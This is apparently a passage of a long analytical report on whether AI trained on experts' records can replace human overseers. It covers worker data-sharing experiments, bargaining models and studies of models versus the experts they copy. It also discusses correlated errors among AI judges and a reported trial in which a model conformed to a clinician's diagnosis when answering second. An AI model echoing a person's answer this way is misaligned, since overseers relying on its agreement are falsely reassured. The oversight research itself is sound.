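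Even the last points do not come purely from tacit knowledge. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the training supplier's version of the same report, defines two of the six tasks as finding where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email. This hardly needs an investor's intuition, but a model that got better at it would raise its average score. Thinking Machines also reports that the model scored 44.8% before training, 73.5% after a standard training method and 84.7% after an improved one. The amount of judgment a model learns from a company's records therefore depends heavily on the training method, and an archive that produces a mediocre model today may produce a good one later without more help from the experts.

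Bridgewater saved its expert investors' time by asking them to label only the doubtful examples. It first trained a model on labels from non-experts, many of which were wrong, then sent the investors only the examples where the model's prediction still differed from the training label. Ford seems to have wanted something similar when it rehired veteran engineers. O'Connor reports that the engineers came back to train its automated quality systems, not to replace them.

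Accuracy here means agreement with investors, so the 84.7% figure doesn't measure whether the investors were right. Bridgewater also doesn't report how often two of its investors agree with each other. The model has learned almost all there is to learn if they agree on 87% of documents, but it is still missing a good deal if they agree on 99%.

The best-known field evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) studied more than 5,000 support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful workers and suggested replies to the others. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, describe the result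 as skilled workers' tacit conversational patterns spreading to their colleagues, with novices and lower-skilled workers gaining most.

We would expect that pattern of gains if the assistant passed on know-how that veterans already had. But software that quickly found the right procedure would also help beginners most, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the know-how was tacit. Workers also still handled the calls, so the study is evidence that know-how can spread between people through a model, but not that the model could replace them. Veterans' pay could still suffer, because an employer has less reason to pay extra for experience if a beginner with the assistant handles calls nearly as well.

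Bridgewater's later figures separate what experts can write down from what a model learns from their decisions, which the earlier study could not do. In other later work, Ekelhart and colleagues ask what happens to the know-how once a company holds it.

### What happens to one correction

Ekelhart and colleagues follow one correction by a support worker. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and the worker replaces it with an approved exception for hardship. The system logs the draft, the new answer and who wrote it. A quality team turns the exchange into an example that the assistant can look up. The draft and the correction also form a preference pair, which engineers may use to tune an adapter, a small add-on that changes a language model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. The engineers can then add the adapter to the assistant's successor.

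| What the company holds | Tracing it to the worker | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Direct, if the log keeps names and records of copies | Feasible for every copy that someone can find |
| Preference pair or model example | Possible if records link it to the log, though it may blend several sources | Difficult once it has merged with other material |
| Tuned adapter | Approximate and open to dispute | Only by deleting the whole adapter, retraining, or using unlearning methods that are hard to verify |
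| Successor system | Very hard without records that span both systems | Deleting the original may change nothing |

Individual corrections are hardest to separate out after tuning. Each training example slightly changes many of the adapter's numbers, and the size of each change depends on the values left by earlier examples. After 10,000 corrections, no separate part of the adapter belongs to the 37th. Subtracting the change from that worker's correction would not give the adapter the company would have had without it, because all the later changes would have been different too.

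A company may promise to erase its logs after 90 days, but if it tuned a model on them in the second week, erasing them leaves the model unchanged. Anyone who wants to be able to withdraw a contribution has to arrange this before training, and Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording the contributor, source and purpose of each item as it enters the system. They describe how the technology works but do not estimate how many employers take a correction through every stage.

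The entanglement also causes problems for employers. If a refinery discovers that one operator's overrides were consistently wrong, it has to find and remove the bad records and retrain the model, because it cannot simply take one operator's habits out of a model trained on the whole crew. It can do this only if it kept the records.

### What the records leave out

Recorded behaviour usually fits more than one rule. An operator might cut the feed to a mill whenever vibration rises, on a machine where the motor current has always risen at the same time. A model that relies on vibration and a model that relies on current will both match the log perfectly. Once a new bearing changes how vibration and current are related, one of the models will be wrong, and the old log doesn't show which. Weber and Taneja describe the general difficulty as an inverse problem with too little data, since many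 different accounts of how an expert thinks fit any finite set of observations. An expert has to decide a case where the candidate rules disagree, because more records of the usual kind don't help, and this is a reason to keep at least some experts available.

Smells and sounds that go unrecorded set a firmer limit on what a model can learn. Suppose 100 moments look identical in a plant's log. In 30 of them the operator stopped a pump because it smelled of burning, and in the other 70 the operator let it run. A model using only that log can agree with the operator at most 70% of the time, by always leaving the pump running, and it will then miss every burning pump. A larger archive of the same readings won't raise that limit, but adding a gas detector or a microphone might. A temperature sensor on the pump may also have recorded the heat. The moments would then differ in the log, and the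 model could learn to stop the pump without any record of the smell.

Emergencies may be too rare to appear in a plant's logs. If a certain failure happens on average once in ten years, a five-year log has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. A specialist with 44 years' experience would have seen about four and could describe them in an interview. Interviews, the oldest method of capture, therefore have an advantage over the newest methods for the events that matter most. A supplier with data from 50 similar plants could expect 25 examples in the same five years, more than any single employer could collect, but the plants would have to be similar enough for an emergency at one to be informative about the others. Near-misses are harder to collect even across many plants, because when a crew quietly prevents an accident, the only record may be a valve movement that looks ordinary.

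Reasons can go into the record if someone asks for them. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes a system that learned from case managers who decide which defendants should enter a prison-diversion programme. Researchers Bingxuan Li, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward wrote 40 reasoning templates with the experts' help and had a language model generate 3,000 artificial cases from them. They then trained the model on those cases to make the connections that case managers make, beyond basic facts such as employment and criminal history.

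This approach relies on interviews again, with a model filling the gaps between the stated rules, so it has the same weakness. An expert's stated reasons may be sincere but mistaken, as the shock experiment that Polanyi cited suggests. The 3,000 cases add variety, but they all come from 40 templates, and a cue that the experts never mentioned is unlikely to appear in any of the cases.

### Whether tacit knowledge stays out of reach

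Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" can seem to show that oversight roles will survive, because overseers cannot give away knowledge they cannot put into words. Weber and Taneja cite a related argument by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, that observers cannot infer people's plans from their behaviour.

The flight simulators are evidence against the strong form of this claim. Few pilots could state how they coordinate stick and throttle from moment to moment, yet programs learned to do it from logs and did it more steadily. Bridgewater's last few points of accuracy are weaker evidence, since they came from labels after the written instructions could improve accuracy no further.

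A more modest version survives, in which a model can reproduce what experts do in familiar conditions but does not learn whatever lets them cope when conditions change. The brittleness of the early clones fits this view, as does the mill with the new bearing, where a model can match every record and still have the wrong rule. Yet Suc and Bratko reduced brittleness by changing what the programs learned, without any better account of what the operator knew. Brittleness is therefore partly an engineering fault that better methods and more varied data can reduce. None of the cases above shows that they can eliminate it in a working plant, where a wrong rule does much more harm than in a simulator.

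The results also don't fit well with Ganuthula and Balaraman's expectation that bodily knowledge will be harder to capture. In the 1990s, programs copied two bodily skills, balancing a pole and flying an aircraft. Judging which news an investor should read takes no physical skill, yet general models with a bare prompt got about half of these judgments wrong in 2026. Flying was easy to copy because a simulator can log every instrument reading and every movement of the stick. A real cockpit adds vibration and smell, and a surgeon's hands feel resistance that may not appear in any log.

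Before building a model, an employer could test how much its records leave out. It could show experienced operators only the logged data from their past shifts, without the room, the noise or the phone calls, and ask what they would have done. If they do as well as they did during those shifts, the log contains what they needed, but if they do much worse, the employer should not expect any model trained on that log to replace them.

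## Whether workers hand over what they know

An employer whose logs leave out too much has to get the rest from the people who do the work. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer and one of the first management consultants, tried to do this in the early twentieth century. He believed that factory workers held a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge", and he sent managers onto the shop floor with stopwatches and notebooks to record every step of every job. As O'Connor recounts in The Straits Times, workers then received instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Strikes broke out where employers adopted his methods. Workers had reason to resist, because a study showing that a job could go faster let the employer demand more work without raising pay to match.

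Taylor's managers could watch workers whether or not they agreed to it. O'Connor thinks today's employers can't do the same, because they need workers' consent and active help to train a company's own AI model. On this view, people with skills that are hard to codify have more leverage than they realise. If O'Connor is right, the weak point in the argument against overseers is its third premise, that workers will let employers record their judgment.

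### What workers do once they know

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested how workers react when they learn that data from their work can train AI. They recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a paid survey website, and randomly assigned each to watch one of two animated videos, both about two minutes long. Both videos described AI systems that handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides. Only the treatment group's video explained that models can learn these tasks from recordings of people doing them, so the workers' own daily data could teach a model some of their skills.

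| What the researchers asked about | Treated group compared with control group |
|---|---|
| Unwillingness to share know-how with the employer (index of five questions) | 35% higher |
| Slowing down, doing worse work or avoiding monitored systems (index of three questions) | 19% higher |
| Willingness to share work-related personal messages or AI prompts | 6% lower |
| Accepting a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring | 10% more likely |
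| Accepting a pay cut in return for a ban on AI that automates core tasks | 3% more likely |
| Letting the researchers train AI on today's survey answers | 3% lower |
| Price for a 100-minute survey to train an AI survey-taker | $13 higher (25%) |
| The same price, after a reminder that others might charge less | $4 higher (10%) |
| Strongly disagreeing that the employer owns records of their work | 95% higher |

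Some of these effects are smaller or less certain than they look. The last one is a rise from 5.8% of workers to about 11%. The 19% and $13 differences could be due to chance, and only one of the five questions behind the 35% figure showed a statistically significant difference on its own. Most of the answers were also statements of intent, which workers could give without having to act on them.

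Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the experiment, reported in the March 2026 paper. The treated group watched a video explaining that AI could be trained on their own survey responses. The researchers then offered all 971 participants $10 for their past survey data. In the treated group 41% refused, against 25% in the control group, so the video led about one person in six to give up $10. This is firmer evidence that people withhold data when they know how it can be used. Still, 59% of the treated group sold, and refusing a survey company is much easier than refusing an employer.

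### Why withholding can leave both sides worse off

Cullen and colleagues explain the reluctance with a model in which a company and its workers bargain in each of two periods, which can be thought of as years. At the start of each year they agree on a wage, and each worker then decides how much know-how to put into the job. The company can't write a contract for know-how it doesn't yet know about, and neither side can commit in the first year to the second year's terms.

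Whatever the worker reveals in the first year trains an AI system. In the second year, the company could use that system to get some output even if the post were empty, so it has less to lose if wage talks fail. The second-year wage is

wage = γ × (θ − α)

- θ (theta) is what the skilled worker produces in a year.
- α (alpha) is what the company could produce with the AI system and no skilled worker.
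- γ (gamma) is the share of the gain from reaching agreement that goes to the worker.

In an invented example, a worker produces 100 a year and gets half of any gain. Without AI, the wage is 50 in both years. If the worker reveals everything and the resulting AI can produce 60, the second-year wage falls to half of the remaining 40, or 20. A worker who holds back half produces only 50 in the first year, but the AI can then produce only 30, so the second-year wage is half of 70, or 35.

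Holding back knowledge takes effort, for example to keep work off monitored channels. Suppose the effort of hiding half of it is as bad for the worker as losing 5 in wages, and the effort of hiding all of it is as bad as losing 30. Hiding the first half is worthwhile because it raises the later wage by 15, which is more than 5. Hiding the other half would raise the wage by another 15 but add effort equivalent to 25, so the worker stops at half.

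| | No AI | AI, worker unaware | AI, worker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year output | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| First-year wage | 50 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Cost of hiding | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second-year output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second-year wage | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| **Worker's total** | **100** | **70** | **72.5** |
| **Company's total** | **100** | **130** | **72.5** |

The first-year wage is 42.5 because both sides anticipate the lower wage to come. The worker produces 50 in the first year, and hiding knowledge costs 5, which leaves 45 to split. The worker gets half of that, 22.5, plus 5 to cover the hiding and 15 to make up for that lower wage.

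While the worker is unaware, the company gains 30 at the worker's expense. Once the worker catches on, both end up 27.5 worse off than if the AI system had never existed. The company would therefore do better to promise not to train on the worker's records, provided the worker believed the promise. This result depends on the figures. An AI system that could outproduce the worker would add output in the second year, which might make up for the loss from hiding in the first.

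### Owning the data alone or together

Workers might stop hiding what they know if they owned the records and could sell them. Under individual ownership, each worker decides whether the company may use their records and at what price. Under collective ownership, the workers decide together, and the company gets all of the records or none.

Suppose two inspectors know the same things. Either one's data would raise the company's output by 100, and adding the other's would raise it no further. When the company bargains with either inspector, it can count on having the other's data, so it would lose nothing from a refusal. Neither inspector therefore has any bargaining power, although their data is worth 100. If they can only sell together, the company would lose the full 100 from a refusal, and if their bargaining strength equals the company's, they would get 50 to divide between them.

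Workers lose less by bargaining alone when their knowledge overlaps less. If the second person's data added 40 to the first person's 100, each could withhold 40 when bargaining alone, or 80 in all, while together they could withhold 140. Someone whose knowledge nobody else shares loses nothing by bargaining alone.

Selling data also affects colleagues' wages. Suppose three identical workers each produce 100, and an AI system can produce 60 after learning from any one of them. If one worker refuses to sell, the company still has the other two's records, so the second-year wage is 20, the same as when the company owned all the data. If the workers own the data collectively, the company would have no workers and no data if talks broke down, so the wage returns to 50.

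Workers nonetheless prefer individual ownership. When Cullen and colleagues asked the treated group about the three policies, 64% favoured individual ownership, compared with 46% each for collective ownership and a ban on using work data for AI. These figures come from the draft's chart, but its text gives about 70% for individual ownership. Most workers would not take a pay cut to get the policy they liked.

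Collective ownership has practical difficulties too. An expert's data may be worth many times a novice's, so the members would have to agree on how to split the money. US law generally lets employers control what employees produce on the job, and employers also own the equipment that records it.

Unions have had more success negotiating how companies use AI than who owns the data. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes several such agreements. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, companies cannot require writers to use AI and cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's pay or credit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. Agreements by the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, also address human oversight of AI-assisted reporting. But the public can recognise a writer's script or an actor's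 likeness, so misuse of these is easier to spot than misuse of an inspector's old decisions would be.

### Sharing with a colleague or with a machine

People can have reasons to keep their know-how to themselves even without AI, so Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked whether workers object more when the recipient is a machine. An agent skill is a package of instructions and examples that an AI system can use when doing similar work. One tool, COLLEAGUE.SKILL, builds such a package from one person's workplace materials.

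The 61 participants were full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management. Each spent about an hour on a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. They wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated coworkers. Software turned their responses into a list of reusable points, which the participants could correct. They then decided whether to release the material to an organisation's repository, which would serve human professionals for a random half of the participants and AI systems for the rest.

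Of the 31 people asked to share what they knew with humans, 30 agreed (96.8%). Of the 30 asked to share with AI, 23 agreed (76.7%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but if one of the seven people who refused to share with AI had agreed, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The reasons people gave help explain the gap. Five people in the AI group and one in the human group mentioned being replaced, and one worried about losing the job "because you have trained AI to replace your functions". The AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, rating this 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.10 in the human group. Eight people in the AI group mentioned wanting to help others, compared with 16 in the human group. The most common worry, that someone would use the material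 out of context, was about equally common in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

Two conditions appealed more to the AI group than to the human group: credit whenever the material was reused, and continuing control over it, including the right to correct or withdraw it. Some people wanted their names left off, however, so credit would need to work without publicity. A right to withdraw is also hard to honour once an employer has tuned a model on the material.

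A large consulting firm is now testing credit for employees who build AI agents trained on their own knowledge, in a trial that Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered in *Creating AI Coworkers*. The firm planned to invite about 5,000 people in roughly 300 teams. In half the teams, employees who build an agent can earn recognition, career advancement and intellectual property that they keep if they leave. Employees in the other teams can also build agents, but they don't get these rewards or hear about them.

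In a second part of the trial, which bears on individual and collective ownership, the firm tells half the employees that it may merge similar agents and share any credit in proportion to what each person contributed. It tells the rest that similar agents will compete. Employees also say in the survey whether they would sign up if a given number of similar coworkers did. The registry lists the trial as running until July 2027 and has no results yet. The results may overstate how many employees are willing, because the researchers expect only 10% to 20% of those invited to respond, and keen people may be more likely to answer.

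### When someone else will sell

A worker's refusal matters only if the company can't get the same knowledge elsewhere. In the example of the three identical workers, each can hide half their know-how at a cost of 5. If the other two share everything, the AI system reaches 60 whatever the third does, so hiding would cost the third worker 5 and gain nothing. If the other two hide half, sharing everything would save the third worker 5 but cut next year's wage by 15. So whether everyone shares or everyone hides half, no worker gains by changing their choice alone. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each worker has less reason to hold back the more their coworkers reveal.

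A crew of three might agree to withhold what they know, but such an agreement is almost hopeless across a profession. If 1,000 experts have the same knowledge and each independently has a 99.5% chance of refusing to sell it, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.7%. The experts' dilemma is that each may prefer that nobody sells, but one who refuses will probably lose the future income anyway and miss the payment too. Retired experts don't face this dilemma because they have no future wage to protect.

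A large market for this knowledge already exists. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that around 30,000 people, including lawyers, doctors and cooks, train AI models for the start-up Mercor. Mercor says it pays an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total (Fortune, 2026). That works out to roughly 23,000 hours of work a day, an average of less than an hour per person.

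Companies that hold valuable data have a similar problem. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a company deciding whether to give data to an AI firm that competes for its users. If the company refuses, the AI firm can buy data from outside experts. In equilibrium, the company shares some of its data. Because the AI firm can hold only a limited amount, this leaves less room for the experts' data and lets the company keep some of its users. This result depends on the capacity limit, which may not apply to a large AI developer.

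Outsiders can't sell all the knowledge an employer needs. A retired operator from another refinery could explain how cracking units generally behave, but not how one particular compressor behaves on a cold night. Only a few people may know that, which makes a joint refusal to share it more realistic. The refusal would still fail if one operator on another shift agreed to help.

Experts may also keep some leverage after a model has learned from them. *No Last Mile* (2026) argues that demand for expert judgment will last because models go out of date as standards change and new kinds of cases appear. If so, experts can bargain each time their employer needs their cooperation to update the model. The argument is theoretical, and it implies lasting work for some experts but not necessarily all.

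### Workers whose actions are logged anyway

Some employers collect the data without asking workers to volunteer it. Song and colleagues mention a backlash among Meta's employees over the company's plan to collect their work activity, including keystrokes and clicks, for AI training. In *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), the legal scholar Ajunwa uses "captured capital" to mean worker data that employers collect coercively to automate the work. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75% of US firms said they collected data through monitoring, and 90% of those said workers could not opt out.

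This undercuts O'Connor's claim that employers need consent, and the claim is weakest for process plants. A refinery's control system records every valve an operator moves from the console, because the company needs those records to run the plant and investigate accidents. An operator could keep a good decision out of the log only by making a worse one, which could damage equipment or hurt somebody. In the bargaining model, the drawbacks of hiding far outweigh the benefits.

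If the operators on a crew know much the same things, the company has no reason to pay any one of them extra for their records, because it could use a colleague's instead. Their pay would then follow the "worker unaware" column of the table, even though they all know what is happening. So the model predicts that the recording goes ahead and that the operators lose out later, when they negotiate their pay.

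NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, trained a model called NYUTron on ten years of notes by its doctors and nurses. A doctor who left a suspicion about a patient out of the notes to keep it from such a model would also keep it from the next doctor to see that patient.

Operators and clinicians can still withhold their reasons. When an operator overrides a controller and the software prompts for a reason, the operator can choose "other" from a menu in a second without putting anyone at risk. The log then records the override but not the phone call or smell that prompted it. Workers can also decline interviews or do careless work when asked to label images or judge unusual cases. Their explanations, labels and judgments matter most where logs are least informative, such as in rare emergencies or when two different rules fit the same records.

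Workers will find it harder to withhold what they know if they give their reasons to an AI assistant as part of the job. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that they may then have to abandon the tools that organise their work in order to withhold expertise. For example, a clinician who dictates notes to an assistant would have to go back to typing them.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about how many operators or clinicians would hold back what they know. Song and colleagues studied only office occupations and warn that healthcare may differ because its stakes and regulations differ. Cullen and colleagues' 2025 sample was 25% managers, 18% people in computing or mathematical jobs and 6% healthcare workers. Operators may be more willing than office workers to explain a warning sign, since their own safety depends on the next shift recognising it. But they may tell that shift in person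 and leave it out of the software.

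## Whether an overseer adds anything to a model of the overseer

An employer that gets past this reluctance might build a model that decides as its overseers would. The overseers would still add something if a person working with the model did better than the model alone. In the 1960s, researchers began comparing experts with models of the same experts, and the models usually did better.

### Models that beat the people they copied

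Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied managers who repeatedly decided how much a factory should produce and how many people it should employ. Bowman used their past decisions to estimate how much weight they gave to each factor, and turned those weights into a rule for future decisions. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, reports that the test cases included ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants around Boston.

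Bowman thought that experienced managers are about right on average but vary too much from one occasion to the next. If the cost of a wrong decision grows with the square of the miss, then

average cost = c × (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance between the manager's average decision and the best one, variance measures the scatter around that average, and c converts the total into money. Suppose the best output is 100 units and a manager averages 103, with a standard deviation of 6. The bracket is then 3² + 6² = 45. A rule that always ordered 103 would remove the variance and leave only the 9 from bias, a saving of 80%. If the manager averaged 110 with the same standard deviation, the same kind of rule would save only about 26%, because it would repeat the larger bias. Remus found that, among students playing a business game, the weaker teams were more biased as well as more erratic,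 so copying a poor decision-maker may help less than Bowman's theory implies.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the best-known comparison. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 questionnaire scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a model that took a weighted sum of the 11 scores, with the weights chosen to reproduce that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. Because he built the models without using the patients' diagnoses, he could then use the diagnoses to test whether the psychologist or the model was more accurate.

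| Who or what rated the patients | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple statistical formula for the diagnosis | 0.44 |

Nobody did well, on a scale where a correlation of 0 means the ratings were useless and 1 means they were perfect. But 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

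A model like this applies the expert's own policy without the expert's bad days. It also throws away any good judgment that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg used an equation that sets one effect against the other:

model's advantage = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- G is how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with the best possible one (0.68 on average).
- R_e is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (0.46).
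- R_s is how well the model reproduces the psychologist's ratings (0.77).
- C is how far the psychologist's departures from the model pick up something real about the patient (0.08).

The models gained about 0.072 from consistency and lost about 0.045 from the judgment they left out. The psychologists did see something the weights did not capture, but their inconsistency hurt them more than this helped. The models' advantage was fairly small, and it would have disappeared if C had been 0.13.

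Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that the experts' weights hardly mattered. On Goldberg's data, random weights with the right signs gave a correlation of 0.30. Equal weights gave 0.34, which beat the typical model of a psychologist. The useful expertise was therefore mostly knowing which scores to look at and whether a high one was a good or a bad sign. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors recorded what they saw in biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features they had recorded did.

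Dawes knew of one published exception to the pattern of models predicting better than the experts they were built from. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some lopsided financial ratios before building the models, and 72% of the models were more accurate than their loan officer.

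Modern copies use far more than weighted sums, but their builders often can't test them as Goldberg did. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed experts, turned their reasoning into written standards, and built AI judges to apply those standards to AI-written answers about the news. They scored the judges against the experts' consensus, so, as with Bridgewater's model, even a perfect score could not show that a judge was better than the experts.

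### Replacing the overseer overnight

Suppose the refinery replaces its night-shift operator with a perfect copy of the operator's past judgment. Given any set of readings, the copy does what the operator would have done on a good day. Goldberg's results suggest that the refinery might run slightly better on ordinary nights.

The copy has only the readings, so the refinery loses whatever else the operator would have seen, heard or been told that night. It may lose a second opinion whose mistakes differ from the controller's. It also loses a person who can be held responsible for what happens.

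### What the copy cannot see

Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, found that new information could reverse Bowman's result. Managers at an electronics company made their first production plans with little information about future sales, and a rule based on their average past behaviour did considerably better. When they later revised the plans using reliable information about sales of particular items, they clearly did better than the rule.

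This kind of information is usually called a broken-leg cue, meaning a rare, decisive fact that a person notices and a model built on past cases does not account for. The name comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the long argument over clinicians and formulas. For example, a formula might predict from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that they have just broken a leg.

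People mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. In several of the studies Meehl reviewed, the formula did at least as well as clinicians who had information it lacked. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions an overseer rightly overrules the model in four exceptional cases and wrongly overrules it in 19 ordinary ones. The overrides do more harm than good unless missing an exception is nearly five times as harmful as a mistaken override. Exceptions are also more memorable than averages. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to do better.

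*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures on when a person's answer should replace a model's. It compares people recruited online with Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker at judging whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factually accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the people's majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%.

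Using the raters' answers for those 280 sentences, about a seventh of the total, made about 30 more of them right. Using their answers for the other 1,638 would have made about 166 more wrong, because the AI was right on roughly 92% of those and the raters on 82%. The raters were not specialists, and an experienced operator might do better.

Sending people only the doubtful cases would not help with broken legs, though. A model with no record of the broken leg would still be confident that the person will go to the cinema. The operator therefore has to watch when the model is confident, even though watching is least rewarding then.

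Today's language models have narrowed this advantage. Meehl's formula had no place to enter a broken leg, but a language model would change its prediction if given that fact, even if no such case appeared in the company's records. The overseer's remaining advantage is noticing the fact, which extra sensors can sometimes detect too.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

If two judges each err in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If they make identical errors, both will be wrong in 5%. Over 100,000 decisions, the second judge leaves 250 errors that neither catches in one case and 5,000 in the other. In general,

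both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each judge's error rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. Even at a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 2.6% of cases, more than ten times the independent rate.

Whether the refinery loses this protection depends on how it uses the copy. If the copy checks an outside supplier's controller, its blind spots overlap with the controller's about as much as the operator's did, so little changes. But the refinery might instead train the controller on the operator's decisions and keep the operator to check it.

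Suppose the operator gets 500 decisions in 10,000 wrong, 300 because of settled misconceptions and 200 through lapses. A model trained on enough of these decisions would average out the lapses but repeat the 300 errors. The operator, checking the model against the same readings, would approve all 300 errors and, through lapses, overrule the model up to 200 times when it was right. The check would therefore only add errors, unless the operator noticed something the readings didn't include. A colleague who shared only half of the misconceptions could catch up to 150 of the 300 errors. An employer that trains a model on its overseers should therefore have someone else check it, perhaps an operator from another site.

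Using a second AI as the checker has the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

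Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much the votes of several AI judges are worth when their errors overlap. Their formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In one study, a panel of ten judges consisted of five small models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

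Disagreement between two AIs is an unreliable way to detect errors, because both can be wrong about the same case. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested a two-agent triage system on 82,332 cases and found that both agents were wrong in 13.4% of them, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. About 57% of the system's errors occurred when the agents agreed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewing AI-written code needs a separate statement of what the code should do, because otherwise it can only check the code against itself.

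Accuracy matters as well as independence, however. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small models with six leading ones, the errors overlapped much less, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Similarly, a human overseer could make very different mistakes from a model and still be too inaccurate to help.

Some evidence suggests that people make different mistakes from models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written medical cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. The paper proposes that each hospital check this for itself by having clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's, then counting the cases that both get wrong.

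Their invented example shows how hard that would be. Out of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is about twice the independent rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap exceeds 1.2 times the independent rate and treating the audit as inconclusive if the margin of error spans that limit. Under this rule, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect that many cases with a confirmed diagnosis before buying a product.

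Independence can also disappear once the overseer and the model start working together, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the way an organisation arranges its reviews can easily destroy it. Amoei and colleagues report an example from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. In a sample of 58 cases, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. The model was conforming to the clinician, so a clinician who took its agreement as confirmation would have been falsely reassured.

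### Someone to answer for the result

A model of the overseer cannot be held accountable for its decisions, but the company could hold someone else accountable, such as the manager who approved the system. One manager could be accountable for many units, so the need for accountability doesn't by itself require a person on every shift.

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that people outside a company should evaluate its AI however capable it becomes, because nobody can credibly grade their own work. Most of them work for Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument supports outside auditors better than it supports the night-shift operator, who works for the refinery.

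Being answerable might make an overseer more careful. If so, the benefit should appear as errors caught, and a trial can measure those.

### Trials of people working with models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of whether a language model helped doctors with diagnosis. Fifty doctors, half of them with the model, each worked through up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, the doctors who had it gained little from its advice.

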